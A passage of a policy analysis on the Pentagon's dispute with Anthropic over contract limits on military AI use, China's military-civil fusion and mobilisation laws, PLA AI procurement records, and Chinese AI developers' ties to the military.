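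This restriction depends heavily on existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI said its contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they changed later.

OpenAI's first published terms on surveillance also relied on existing law, which lets agencies buy Americans' personal data. After employees and customers objected, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause in March against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. This contractual limit goes beyond the law, but it covers only deliberate surveillance, so it might not apply when an agency collects Americans' records while looking for foreigners.

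OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov, the version it built for national-security customers. According to Lin's order, a monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything. The Pentagon thus punished Anthropic, which had the stricter contract, although OpenAI may have had more practical means of stopping a forbidden use.

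Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked in March. He was criticising a competitor, but he had a point about surveillance. A filter can detect a request to make nerve gas, but it can't easily determine whether a list of phone records was obtained by court order or from a data broker, or whether the people on it are Americans. OpenAI's filters may also conflict with the rule in Trump's June memorandum against suppliers blocking military AI.

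Google's classified agreement, signed in April, lets the government use the company's models for any lawful purpose. According to press reports, it says the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. xAI accepted all lawful uses without announcing any limits of its own.

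### Would Anthropic have had a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

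The best evidence for this concern is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. Lin described the proposal as an offer of flexibility, which it was, since the alternative was no exceptions. But it would also have let Anthropic decide whether a military emergency justified an exception.

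A limit that both sides agree on beforehand is different. The Pentagon knew about the two prohibitions for two years and could have bought another model for any use they ruled out. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have intervened in an operation. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prohibit, so that clause should have made little difference to its work.

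The veto argument is more convincing when a customer has no alternative. Until early 2026 Claude was the only model that officials had authorised for classified settings, so a disagreement over the meaning of "mass surveillance" could have interrupted work that no other model was authorised to take over. Axios reported that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

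Besides using several suppliers, the Pentagon could require long notice before any of them withdraws. A contract could also let the Pentagon interpret disputed terms during an operation and leave the company to sue or end the contract afterwards. None of these measures requires treating the company as a saboteur. Even Rozenshtein, who thinks suppliers should not choose the military's missions, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

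### Can partners be voluntary if refusal is punished?

Any customer can take its business elsewhere, and doing so isn't necessarily coercion, but Hegseth's order to contractors would also have cost Anthropic the business of other companies. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

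In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), industry groups argued that the harm to the wider technology sector had no justified connection to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting their competitor. When Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in April, it had seen what could happen to a company that refused. It may have wanted the contract anyway, but its acceptance is weaker evidence of free choice than it would have been a year earlier. The same caution applies to inferring free choice from Chinese companies' sales to the PLA.

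The United States still has some voluntary partners. Anthropic kept briefing officials about its Mythos model and helping agencies use it to defend against hackers, at no cost to national-security customers. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, it signed the White House accord. A company can avoid this kind of exclusion by never selling to the Pentagon, but the government can still restrict it in other ways. In June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites that step as a reason for a more stable system of regulation.

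Developers may become less cooperative without refusing outright. Safety testing works best when they tell officials about their models' faults, but the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's past refusals as evidence against Anthropic. The court's opinion gives other developers a reason to say less about how their models fail, or to weaken safeguards that might annoy a military customer. No company is known to have done either, but officials who depend on voluntary disclosure would struggle to notice if one did.

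## What is China's military-civil fusion, and must companies take part?

Chinese law places no general duty on companies to share their technology with the PLA. It does require them to help the intelligence services when asked, prepare for a national mobilisation and carry out assigned tasks during one. Officials can also press a company without citing any law, and a Chinese company that refused would find it much harder than Anthropic did to challenge its government in court. Still, the Chinese government has mostly tried to attract military suppliers with contracts, investment and simpler procedures.

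### From Deng to Xi

China's leaders have wanted civilian and military industry to work together since at least the early 1980s. Deng Xiaoping's version, *junmin jiehe* (civil-military integration), aimed to make economic growth and military modernisation support each other. Progress was slow. In the 1990s and 2000s, private companies struggled to raise the money or build the skills to enter the arms business, as Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai write in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). The PLA kept buying from state-owned conglomerates. Corruption and familiarity seem to have led some senior officers to favour them even when a private company had a better product.

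In 2007 President Hu Jintao urged the Communist Party's congress to "take a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". The new word, *ronghe* or "fusion", gradually replaced the old one. By CSIS's count, the phrase appeared four times in the five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 and ten times in the next.

Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, announced a central commission to run it, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Military-Civil Fusion*. Xi became its first director, and the provinces set up their own commissions. A strategy outline followed in 2018, but the government has not published it in full, according to Kania's (2023) testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*. Kania and Laskai interpret this attention as a sign of weakness, since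 Xi would have had less reason to take charge personally if the earlier reforms had worked.

### Zones, laboratories, licences, tenders and funds

The AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center in the northern city of Tianjin combines several of the strategy's instruments. The city government set it up, and it is associated with the National Supercomputing Center and works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. It also partners with SubBlue, a company that makes underwater robots for defence and commercial customers.

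Tianjin's industrial parks bring together AI and supercomputing organisations. Other local governments have zones for other technologies, such as Hainan's zone for deep-sea equipment. In Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, an industry alliance of about 600 members promotes joint research. The central government sets the general direction, but local officials design many of the projects, so their quality varies from place to place.

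Joint laboratories and research partnerships, such as the one between the Tianjin centre and the academy, let civilian scientists work on military problems. For example, the search company Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence manufacturer, where they reportedly studied AI for command and control.

A company needs a licence, the Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, to develop or make advanced weapons. About 1,000 private companies held one in 2016. The PLA had more private suppliers than that, because many kinds of military work don't require the certificate. SubBlue would presumably need one to develop an armed robot, but perhaps not to share research with the Tianjin centre. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licences,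 which excluded many of China's leading technology companies. The security company Qihoo 360 moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

Public tender platforms are meant to help companies that have no contacts in the armed forces. In 2015 the PLA's Equipment Development Department opened a website to advertise what it wants to buy. Two years later, the science commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, created a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology and adapt it quickly. Kania reports that the group's projects have ranged from COVID equipment to drone swarms. The armed forces also run competitions, including an annual one for uncrewed ground vehicles.

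The investment funds attract the most attention abroad because the sums look enormous. Between 2015 and early 2021, central and local governments and their commercial partners launched more than 35 funds for companies connected with military-civil fusion. The announced total was 447 billion yuan, or about $68.5 billion.

That total is a poor measure of spending. It was a target for several years, some funds claimed more than they had raised, and others did not spend all they had. Kania and Laskai suspect that some of the money may have gone back to the state-owned arms industry, which would do little to bring in new companies. In her 2023 testimony, Kania put the funding for roughly 2016 to 2020 at tens of billions of yuan, or several billion dollars. The two figures may cover different funds, but the gap between them is a good reason not to compare the larger one with an American budget.

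Kania also warned that the results of centres like Tianjin's are hard to evaluate. Local officials have an incentive to announce partnerships that match the leadership's priorities, whether or not the PLA gets anything useful from them.

### Four myths about fusion

Kania and Laskai tried to correct four beliefs that they considered common in American debates. The first was that Xi invented fusion. The second was that it gives China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage. They replied that the strategy was incomplete and that state-owned conglomerates still protected their monopolies. The third was that Chinese law requires companies to take part. The fourth was that nearly every company already does, so almost any collaboration with Chinese researchers will help the PLA.

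Against the fourth, they cited Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in supporting roles. The estimate for 2010 was below 1 per cent. Commercial work often paid better, and companies with visible military ties could lose customers abroad. Universities were more involved, with several hundred receiving military funding, teaching military students or doing defence research.

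The 2 per cent estimate is old, and procurement records are more recent. The estimate also counts all companies equally, whatever their importance. If the 2 per cent included the country's best AI developers, the PLA would have much of what it wanted from private industry.

CNAS's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021) acknowledges that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, but criticizes accusations made without evidence. When the first Trump administration tried to ban the video app TikTok, it called the app an active participant in fusion but offered little proof that the app had harmed national security.

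Supporters of the third myth included Pence, Pompeo and the investor Peter Thiel, who claimed that China had recently changed its constitution to make researchers there share all their work with the PLA. Kania and Laskai think Thiel confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's charter, which binds only party members. The party added fusion to its charter in 2017, in a list of strategies that also includes rural revitalisation and sustainable development, but the passage contains no requirements for companies.

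Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation compulsory. Chinese experts complained that fusion lacked a proper legal basis, and the national legislature had been considering a special law since 2012 without passing one. Kania and Laskai argue that Beijing would not need such a law if it already had all the powers that American officials described. Their argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the drafters were also trying to settle who owns inventions and how to transfer technology between military and civilian organisations. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the government mostly offered incentives and removed obstacles.

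### What the intelligence law requires

People who believe companies have a legal duty to take part often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation", but the law does not define "necessary".

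These agencies include military intelligence, so the PLA can use the law too. Officers with the right documents may enter restricted premises, question staff and examine or take files (Article 16). They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them afterwards and pay for any losses (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or criminal charges in serious cases (Article 28).

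An officer could plausibly use these powers to demand a foreign official's conversations with a Chinese chatbot, so foreign governments have good reason to keep sensitive information off such services. The law is much harder to read as an order to help build weapons, because it covers intelligence work rather than buying equipment, such as software to steer a drone.

Articles 8 and 27 require the agencies to respect the rights of organisations and allow anyone to report abuses. A company could in principle object that a demand was unlawful, but these protections are weak because the company would be complaining about the security services to other parts of the same party-state.

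Other laws impose even vaguer duties. The National Security Law of 2015 gives companies and citizens "duties and obligations to safeguard national security", and the party's idea of national security includes economics, science and technology. Kania and Laskai accept that officials could stretch such wording to demand help with military technology. But they point out that it does not explicitly require this, and that decades of similar provisions did little to bring civilian companies into defence work.

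### What the mobilisation law requires

The National Defence Mobilisation Law gives the state stronger powers over companies, mostly in an emergency. Thorne (2024) explains in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* that mobilisation gathers labour and economic resources for wars and other emergencies, and lets the authorities requisition private property. China's legislature revised the 2010 law on 28 August 2026, and the revision took effect on 1 October. People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives the official text.

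Article 10 requires all organisations and citizens to complete "preparations for national defence mobilisation in accordance with the law" in peacetime. Once the state decides to mobilise, they must complete "the prescribed mobilisation tasks".

The peacetime duties are narrower than this suggests. Under Article 26, companies in official surveys of the country's mobilisation potential must supply accurate information, which might include how much computing power they have. Article 47 also requires organisations that have taken on military research or production to keep reserves of equipment, technology, data and software, and to hold regular drills. To recruit more such organisations, the state "encourages and supports" participation and uses market mechanisms (Article 48).

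Articles 27 to 29 come closest to compulsory fusion in peacetime. Government departments and the Central Military Commission's staff draw up a catalogue of construction projects and products that are closely related to defence. Anything in the catalogue must have defence functions, and officials must consult the military while the maker is designing it. The law does not name the products. If the catalogue included a type of AI system or data centre, its developer would have to meet military requirements without choosing to become a supplier. That would be an important exception to Kania and Laskai's conclusion, but it would not entitle the PLA to all of the company's technology.

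China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) highlights a new provision under which the state "develops national defense mobilization capabilities in emerging fields". The provision, Article 8, could well cover AI, but it gives companies no specific task.

After a decision to mobilise, companies have far less choice. Those that supply technology, data or software for military production must put that work first, and the state compensates military producers for direct losses (Article 49). The American Defense Production Act lets the government require similar priority even without a mobilisation. According to Datenna (2026), which sells intelligence about Chinese companies, Article 60 obliges telecommunications, network security and other listed industries to provide defence services. AI is not on Datenna's list, but many AI companies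 work in industries that are.

Governments at county level and above may also take civilian resources when reserves run short, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that the revision extends this power from requisition, which is normally temporary, to expropriation, which transfers ownership. A developer could therefore lose its data centre permanently. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses, but a company that disputed the amount would have little bargaining power.

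The conditions for mobilisation have widened too. The 2010 law covered threats to "national sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity and security", according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. The 2026 version adds threats to China's "development interests", which could include a trade blockade. The legislature's standing committee normally decides whether to mobilise, but under Article 14 the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act first if a direct threat requires an immediate response.

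*Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, concludes that the revision considerably expands the state's ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly, though it is not revolutionary. The paper also concludes that the revision strengthens Xi's direct control and in practice removes state bodies from the decision. If so, the standing committee's vote would be a formality.

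### Can the party get help without a law?

Statutes may matter less in a country where the ruling party controls the courts. An official who wants a company's technology may only have to ask, and the company cannot easily sue or complain to the press. Kania and Laskai accept this argument. They write that pressure outside the law can make a company hand over technology, and that Xi has increased the party's influence through party committees inside technology companies and favourable finance tied to party goals.

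But they doubt that such pressure is routine or works well as a general policy. Companies have sometimes resisted even direct requests. When the internet regulator asked the taxi-app company Didi for user data, Didi delayed, then handed it over on paper, which was much harder to use than digital files. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Even state-owned companies often obey the party only symbolically.

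These examples come from before or around the start of the government's campaign against large technology companies, which began in late 2020. In 2022 regulators fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (then $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The fine did not punish Didi for the printouts, but it showed technology companies how much displeasing the regulator could cost them. Companies have probably resisted less often since.

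Kania and Laskai also argue that coercion works better for a single invention than for a whole industry. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot force every supplier to be inventive. In 2023 Kania still thought forced transfers were feasible but "unlikely to be a systemic or scalable solution".

This argument is less reassuring for AI, because a trained model is a set of files and one successful demand could give the PLA a working copy. The PLA would still need engineers to adapt the model to military data and connect it to other systems, and to get later versions it would have to make another demand or find a willing partner. It could get the files for open-weight models without coercing anyone.

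The party's power to coerce is therefore a reason for caution about any Chinese company, but it does not show that a particular company has helped the PLA. Likewise, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic did not put every American developer under the Pentagon's control.

### Why the phrase disappeared

Xi seems to have last mentioned military-civil fusion in public in 2019. The government's annual work reports have not used the phrase since that year, and it does not appear in the five-year plans of March 2021 and March 2026. Ryan Martinson attributes this silence to American pressure in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*. In 2020 President Trump used the policy to justify visa restrictions and then a ban on investing in certain Chinese companies, so organisations that advertised their part in fusion risked being penalised.

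Companies also became less open about military-civil fusion. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure the name of an important state fund that invests in dual-use technology.

Martinson's best evidence that the policy survived is that the organisations behind it also survived. Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong province's 2021 plan listed a separate fusion plan that the province never published. In Qingdao, a laboratory shared by civilian scientists and the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but kept working on undersea warfare, including gliders that listen for submarines.

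This is convincing evidence that Beijing did not abolish fusion. It is weaker evidence of how active the policy is, because a commission can keep its office and website long after losing influence. Martinson's examples of continuing military research are mostly maritime and do not show how much AI companies contribute. He writes that fusion "requires" Chinese companies to support military development, but cites no law requiring it.

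The Chinese government still publishes much of the substance of military-civil fusion, although it has moved the name and some plans out of public view. Martinson goes further and thinks Beijing moved the whole programme "into the shadows". But Article 4 of the 2026 mobilisation law includes the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which Kania, quoting Xi, gives as the strategy's aim. The five-year plan of March 2026 also has a section on the subject, which Tang examines.

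In that section, the government says it will have the armed forces submit their requirements to civilian planners and will coordinate military strategy with local development plans. It also intends to share resources between the military and civilians, bring their technical standards closer together and build defence needs into major infrastructure. Several of these aims had appeared in earlier plans, but the "green channels" for civilian technology were new.

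Tang thinks the repetition reflects disappointment with past reforms. The PLA's own newspaper warned in 2019 that fusion was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the certificates that suppliers need. War on the Rocks attributes the difficulties to a system that rewards political patronage over professional competence. Xi has responded with stricter regulations and with purges, including in the PLA department that buys equipment. Tang thinks these measures could make officers less likely to ignore the new plan, and warns that military-civil fusion could advance faster by 2030 than it has so far.

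## What do Chinese military procurement records show?

Public procurement records show that hundreds of companies with no declared state owner sell AI-related goods to the PLA, but that state-owned firms receive most of the money, at least where the records include a price. These records are better evidence of what the PLA buys than speeches or five-year plans, but they cover only the purchases it advertises. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have published three studies of the records.

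### From requirement to award notice

A military purchase can produce several documents. A unit describes what it needs in a "requirement" and may ask suppliers about products or prices. It then publishes a tender (an invitation to bid), compares the offers and announces the winner in an award notice. Sometimes it chooses a single supplier without competition, which is called sole-source procurement. The early documents are evidence of demand and the award notices are evidence of supply, as Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy explain in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021).

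An award notice has a title and usually names the buyer and the supplier, and many give the price. After a competition, the notice typically lists two or three bidders, with the winner first. The PLA sometimes replaces words with a row of Xs, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. CSET also removed details that would identify where it found the notices.

China's official military procurement records include purchases by state-owned arms makers as well as military units, so a company can be a buyer in one notice and a seller in another. Fedasiuk and colleagues found 18,354 public award notices from April to November 2020 for equipment ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The PLA's five main service branches issued only 3,726 of these notices, and arms makers, research institutes, military academies and regional commands issued the rest.

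About a quarter of the 66,207 procurement records in the collection were confidential or secret. The PLA classified more than half of the requirements, which come early in the process, but only about one in eight award notices, so outsiders can learn more about who won a contract than about why a unit wanted the product.

### 343 contracts from 2020

To find purchases of AI, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the public award notices for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They read these and discarded 180, including notices about military education that matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

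The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and reconnaissance, and 38 for maintenance and logistics. Only 15 were for command and control, although the researchers thought the most important projects of this kind were probably secret. The 205 contracts with a price averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data.

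Of the 273 suppliers named in the notices, 166 (61 per cent) were private companies. In one passage the researchers describe this as 61 per cent of the contracts, but their figures are for suppliers. They did not calculate how much money each type of supplier received. Most companies won a single contract, and no private company won more than four.

Their estimate that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI is also uncertain. They applied AI's 1.9 per cent share of the award notices to an equipment budget of about $86 billion, which also pays for warships and missiles. This method is accurate only if AI contracts cost as much on average as other equipment contracts. The AI contracts with listed prices totalled only $49 million over eight months. The researchers called $1.6 billion a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret, but the true figure could be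 lower if AI contracts are smaller than others.

The study is now mainly useful as history. The contracts date from two years before ChatGPT's release, and the Strategic Support Force, the service branch that awarded the most of them, no longer exists.

### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024?

McFaul and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale for January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for a long list of AI-related Chinese terms, then sorted the results both by checking each title for particular words and by asking an OpenAI language model whether the purchase fitted their definition of AI. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

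This left 2,857 award notices. At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won at least one. The researchers then used company websites and business registrations to look up the 338 that won two or more. If a winner reported a parent organisation, the researchers credited its contracts to the parent.

Of these 338 repeat winners, 243 were nontraditional vendors, which report no state owner. Another 55 were research institutions, mostly civilian universities, and the other 40 were state-owned firms.

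The organizations that won the most contracts were established military suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) won 90. iFlytek Digital led the nontraditional vendors with 20, including contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and decision-support software. Another vendor, PIESAT, received about $222,000 for a virtual system to train drone operators.

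Some of the universities are better known for civilian research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. An Australian research institute that tracks the military ties of Chinese universities had rated that university "low risk". A foreign university that relies on such ratings to choose research partners could miss recent work for the PLA.

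### Most of the suppliers, a quarter of the money

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the values of the contracts suggest that private firms do not do most of the PLA's AI work.

| Repeat winners | Organisations | Contracts won | Recorded value | Share of contracts | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 48% | 26% |
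| State-owned firms | 40 | about 411 | $242.9 million | 26% | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 26% | 11% |

The percentages and the number of contracts for state-owned firms are calculated from McFaul and colleagues' figures. The three groups' priced contracts total $387.1 million, of which $100.8 million is 26 per cent. State-owned firms received nearly two and a half times as much money as nontraditional vendors from just over half as many contracts.

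State-owned firms won bigger contracts than nontraditional vendors. Among contracts with a listed price, the average was worth $747,340 for a state-owned firm and $170,048 for a nontraditional vendor. A CETC institute in Nanjing won a single $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data, which is as much as a nontraditional vendor would earn from 30 average contracts.

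The claim that private firms do most of the work is therefore true by number of repeat suppliers, 72 per cent of which were nontraditional vendors. It is roughly true by number of contracts, since these vendors had the largest share but not quite a majority, and false by contract value.

These figures leave out more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, because the researchers did not classify them. Many may be small companies. If every unclassified organisation were a nontraditional vendor, that group would have won about 70 per cent of the contracts in the dataset, but its share of the money in priced contracts would rise to only 47 per cent. Those contracts totalled $535.5 million, of which the unclassified organisations received $148.4 million.

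Missing prices are also unlikely to reverse the result. About a quarter of the notices give no price, but the proportion is almost the same for nontraditional vendors (22 per cent) as for state-owned firms (21 per cent). Even if the state-owned firms' unpriced contracts were worth nothing, the nontraditional vendors' 170 or so unpriced contracts would have to average more than $800,000 each for the two groups' totals to match. That is nearly five times the average of the vendors' priced contracts.

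Price is an imperfect measure of military importance. A $200,000 algorithm that helps a missile find a ship could matter more than $5 million of data storage. The award notices also don't include which products the PLA could not have got elsewhere, so they alone can't be used to determine how far it depends on private firms.

### What the award notices leave out

The priced contracts are a tiny part of Chinese military spending, which McFaul and colleagues put at several hundred billion dollars a year. One large secret programme could be worth more than all the contracts in the dataset combined. Until recently the PLA bought major weapons only from state-owned firms, so a larger share of the missing contracts probably went to those firms, and their true share of the money may be higher than 63 per cent.

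These totals are not comparable with the Pentagon's four agreements of up to $200 million each with American developers, because the American figures are maximums and the Chinese ones exclude all secret procurement.

Ownership is also uncertain because the researchers relied on company disclosures. The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in its subsidiary iFlytek Digital in 2021, and the ultimate owners after the sale included iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the researchers count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it reports no state owner.

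Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, is an even less typical private company. Its founder had helped design fighter jets at a state-owned aircraft institute, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The researchers describe this as one of the first known sales of a complete military system to the PLA by a company that was not state-owned. The sale is good evidence that the PLA will buy from new suppliers, but it does little to show that those suppliers are independent of the state.

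The study's broad definition of AI covers purchases that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may support them, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. Words such as "data", "software" and "server" in a title counted in favour of including a notice. Some of the 2,857 contracts may therefore be for ordinary computing. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched much more narrowly, for two Chinese words that mean roughly "smart" and "intelligence", and flagged only 1,617 tenders among more than 850,000 records since 2020.

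The rise from 343 contracts in eight months of 2020 to 1,249 in the last eight months of 2024 does not show that the PLA's purchases of AI more than tripled, because definitions vary so much. A comparison within the newer dataset is safer. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of 2023 and 2024. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent they report. The recorded value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Some of this growth could have come from the PLA publishing more of its purchases.

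The researchers also tried to measure competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the notices listed them as bidders, almost the same share as state-owned firms (63 per cent). The researchers took this as a sign that state-owned firms face more competition than outsiders had believed. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so bids ranked fourth or lower are not counted as losses. The two groups may also have been bidding for different kinds of contract.

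Finally, the study does not establish that military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy. But China's technology industry was also growing quickly then, and many of these companies might have started anyway. McFaul and colleagues conclude only that Beijing's efforts to widen its supplier base "may be yielding results". A stronger test would compare similar companies inside and outside a fusion zone, or the mix of suppliers before and after a particular reform.

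### What does the PLA ask for?

Award notices give little more than a title for most purchases, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the requests that come before awards. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, including open tenders, requests for price quotations and announcements of plans to buy. The researchers translated the documents with a language model, then read a large number themselves. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

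One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library by keyword or description, replace a person's face or whole head in a video, and generate artificial scenes with speech. The PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes made by others.

Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Such a system could coordinate surveillance or quickly pass a target's position from the drone that found it to a weapon that could hit it.

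The PLA also wanted equipment to guard its bases. One request was for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras, some of them wearable, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other requests included facial recognition that could identify people wearing masks, and licence plate readers like those in commercial car parks.

Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for ways to find ships and submarines, which they interpret as an effort to overcome American strengths at sea. They also think the PLA wants software to help with decisions partly because it doubts the judgement of its officers.

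Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers infer from this that the PLA is trying out prototypes and expects some to fail. But many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which would exclude the newest start-ups. Some requests nevertheless named models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. Others specified American chips.

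A request is weaker evidence than an award because the PLA may not find a supplier or may dislike what it gets. The researchers could not tell which systems worked or whether any unit adopted them. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because one project can produce several requests and some awards are missing.

The wording of the requests can also mislead. The Chinese word for "target" also means an object being observed, so a request for "target detection" in space may be unrelated to attacking satellites. In some space requests, "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbit calculations. Probasco and colleagues included such cases when they were unsure.

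Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements. The original requests are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so readers have to rely on the researchers' description of the deepfake library. By contrast, CSET published all 343 award notices behind its 2021 study, which readers could reclassify themselves.

American armed forces also publish wish lists. In one from 2024, the Joint Special Operations Command asked for technology to create convincing fake people on social media, with video and sound. The document is evidence of American interest in deepfakes, but not that American forces have used them, and the Chinese request should be read the same way.

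Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such sensitive requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, which would not otherwise hear about the work. If they are right, the PLA advertises most openly when it most wants new suppliers, so nontraditional vendors would be more common in the public notices than in its purchases as a whole. Even their 26 per cent share of the recorded money could then overstate their part in the PLA's AI work.

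## Do China's leading AI developers work for its military?

The PLA uses DeepSeek's models, and very likely Alibaba's and Zhipu's. But most of the public evidence concerns military researchers and outside companies adapting models that anyone can download, which they can do without the developer's help. American officials accuse DeepSeek and Alibaba of much closer cooperation, but have published little evidence for it. The Pentagon has put Alibaba and Baidu on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies, though the law behind the list doesn't require proof that a company works for the PLA.

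### Five degrees of connection

A developer's connection with an army can take several forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The military downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers.
2. An outside company builds the model into a product for the military.
3. The developer itself sells models or services to the military.
4. The developer shares data or staff with the military, for example in a joint laboratory.
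5. The state directs the developer's research towards military aims.

If the PLA downloads a model or uses it through another company's product, that is evidence that the PLA finds the model useful, but the developer may not have agreed to the use or known about it. Sales, shared staff and state direction all involve the developer, so claims about them need evidence about the developer itself, such as a contract in its name. The scale measures the developer's involvement rather than military value, since a free copy of a country's best model could help an army more than a small contract with the company that made it.

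OpenAI and Google, which sell to the Pentagon, have closer documented ties to a military than DeepSeek does. But American companies usually announce such deals, while Chinese companies have good reason to keep them quiet, because publicity could bring American restrictions.

### DeepSeek in PLA tenders

DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025, and PLA organisations were soon asking for products based on the company's models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for such products. They say the PLA's procurement website publishes around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would publish as many records in five weeks as Datenna collected for the whole period since 2020, so the two figures may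 cover different things. Notices that name DeepSeek are a small share of the total on either count.

That same month, Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. They had received the Jamestown study early but could not verify all the tenders it cited.

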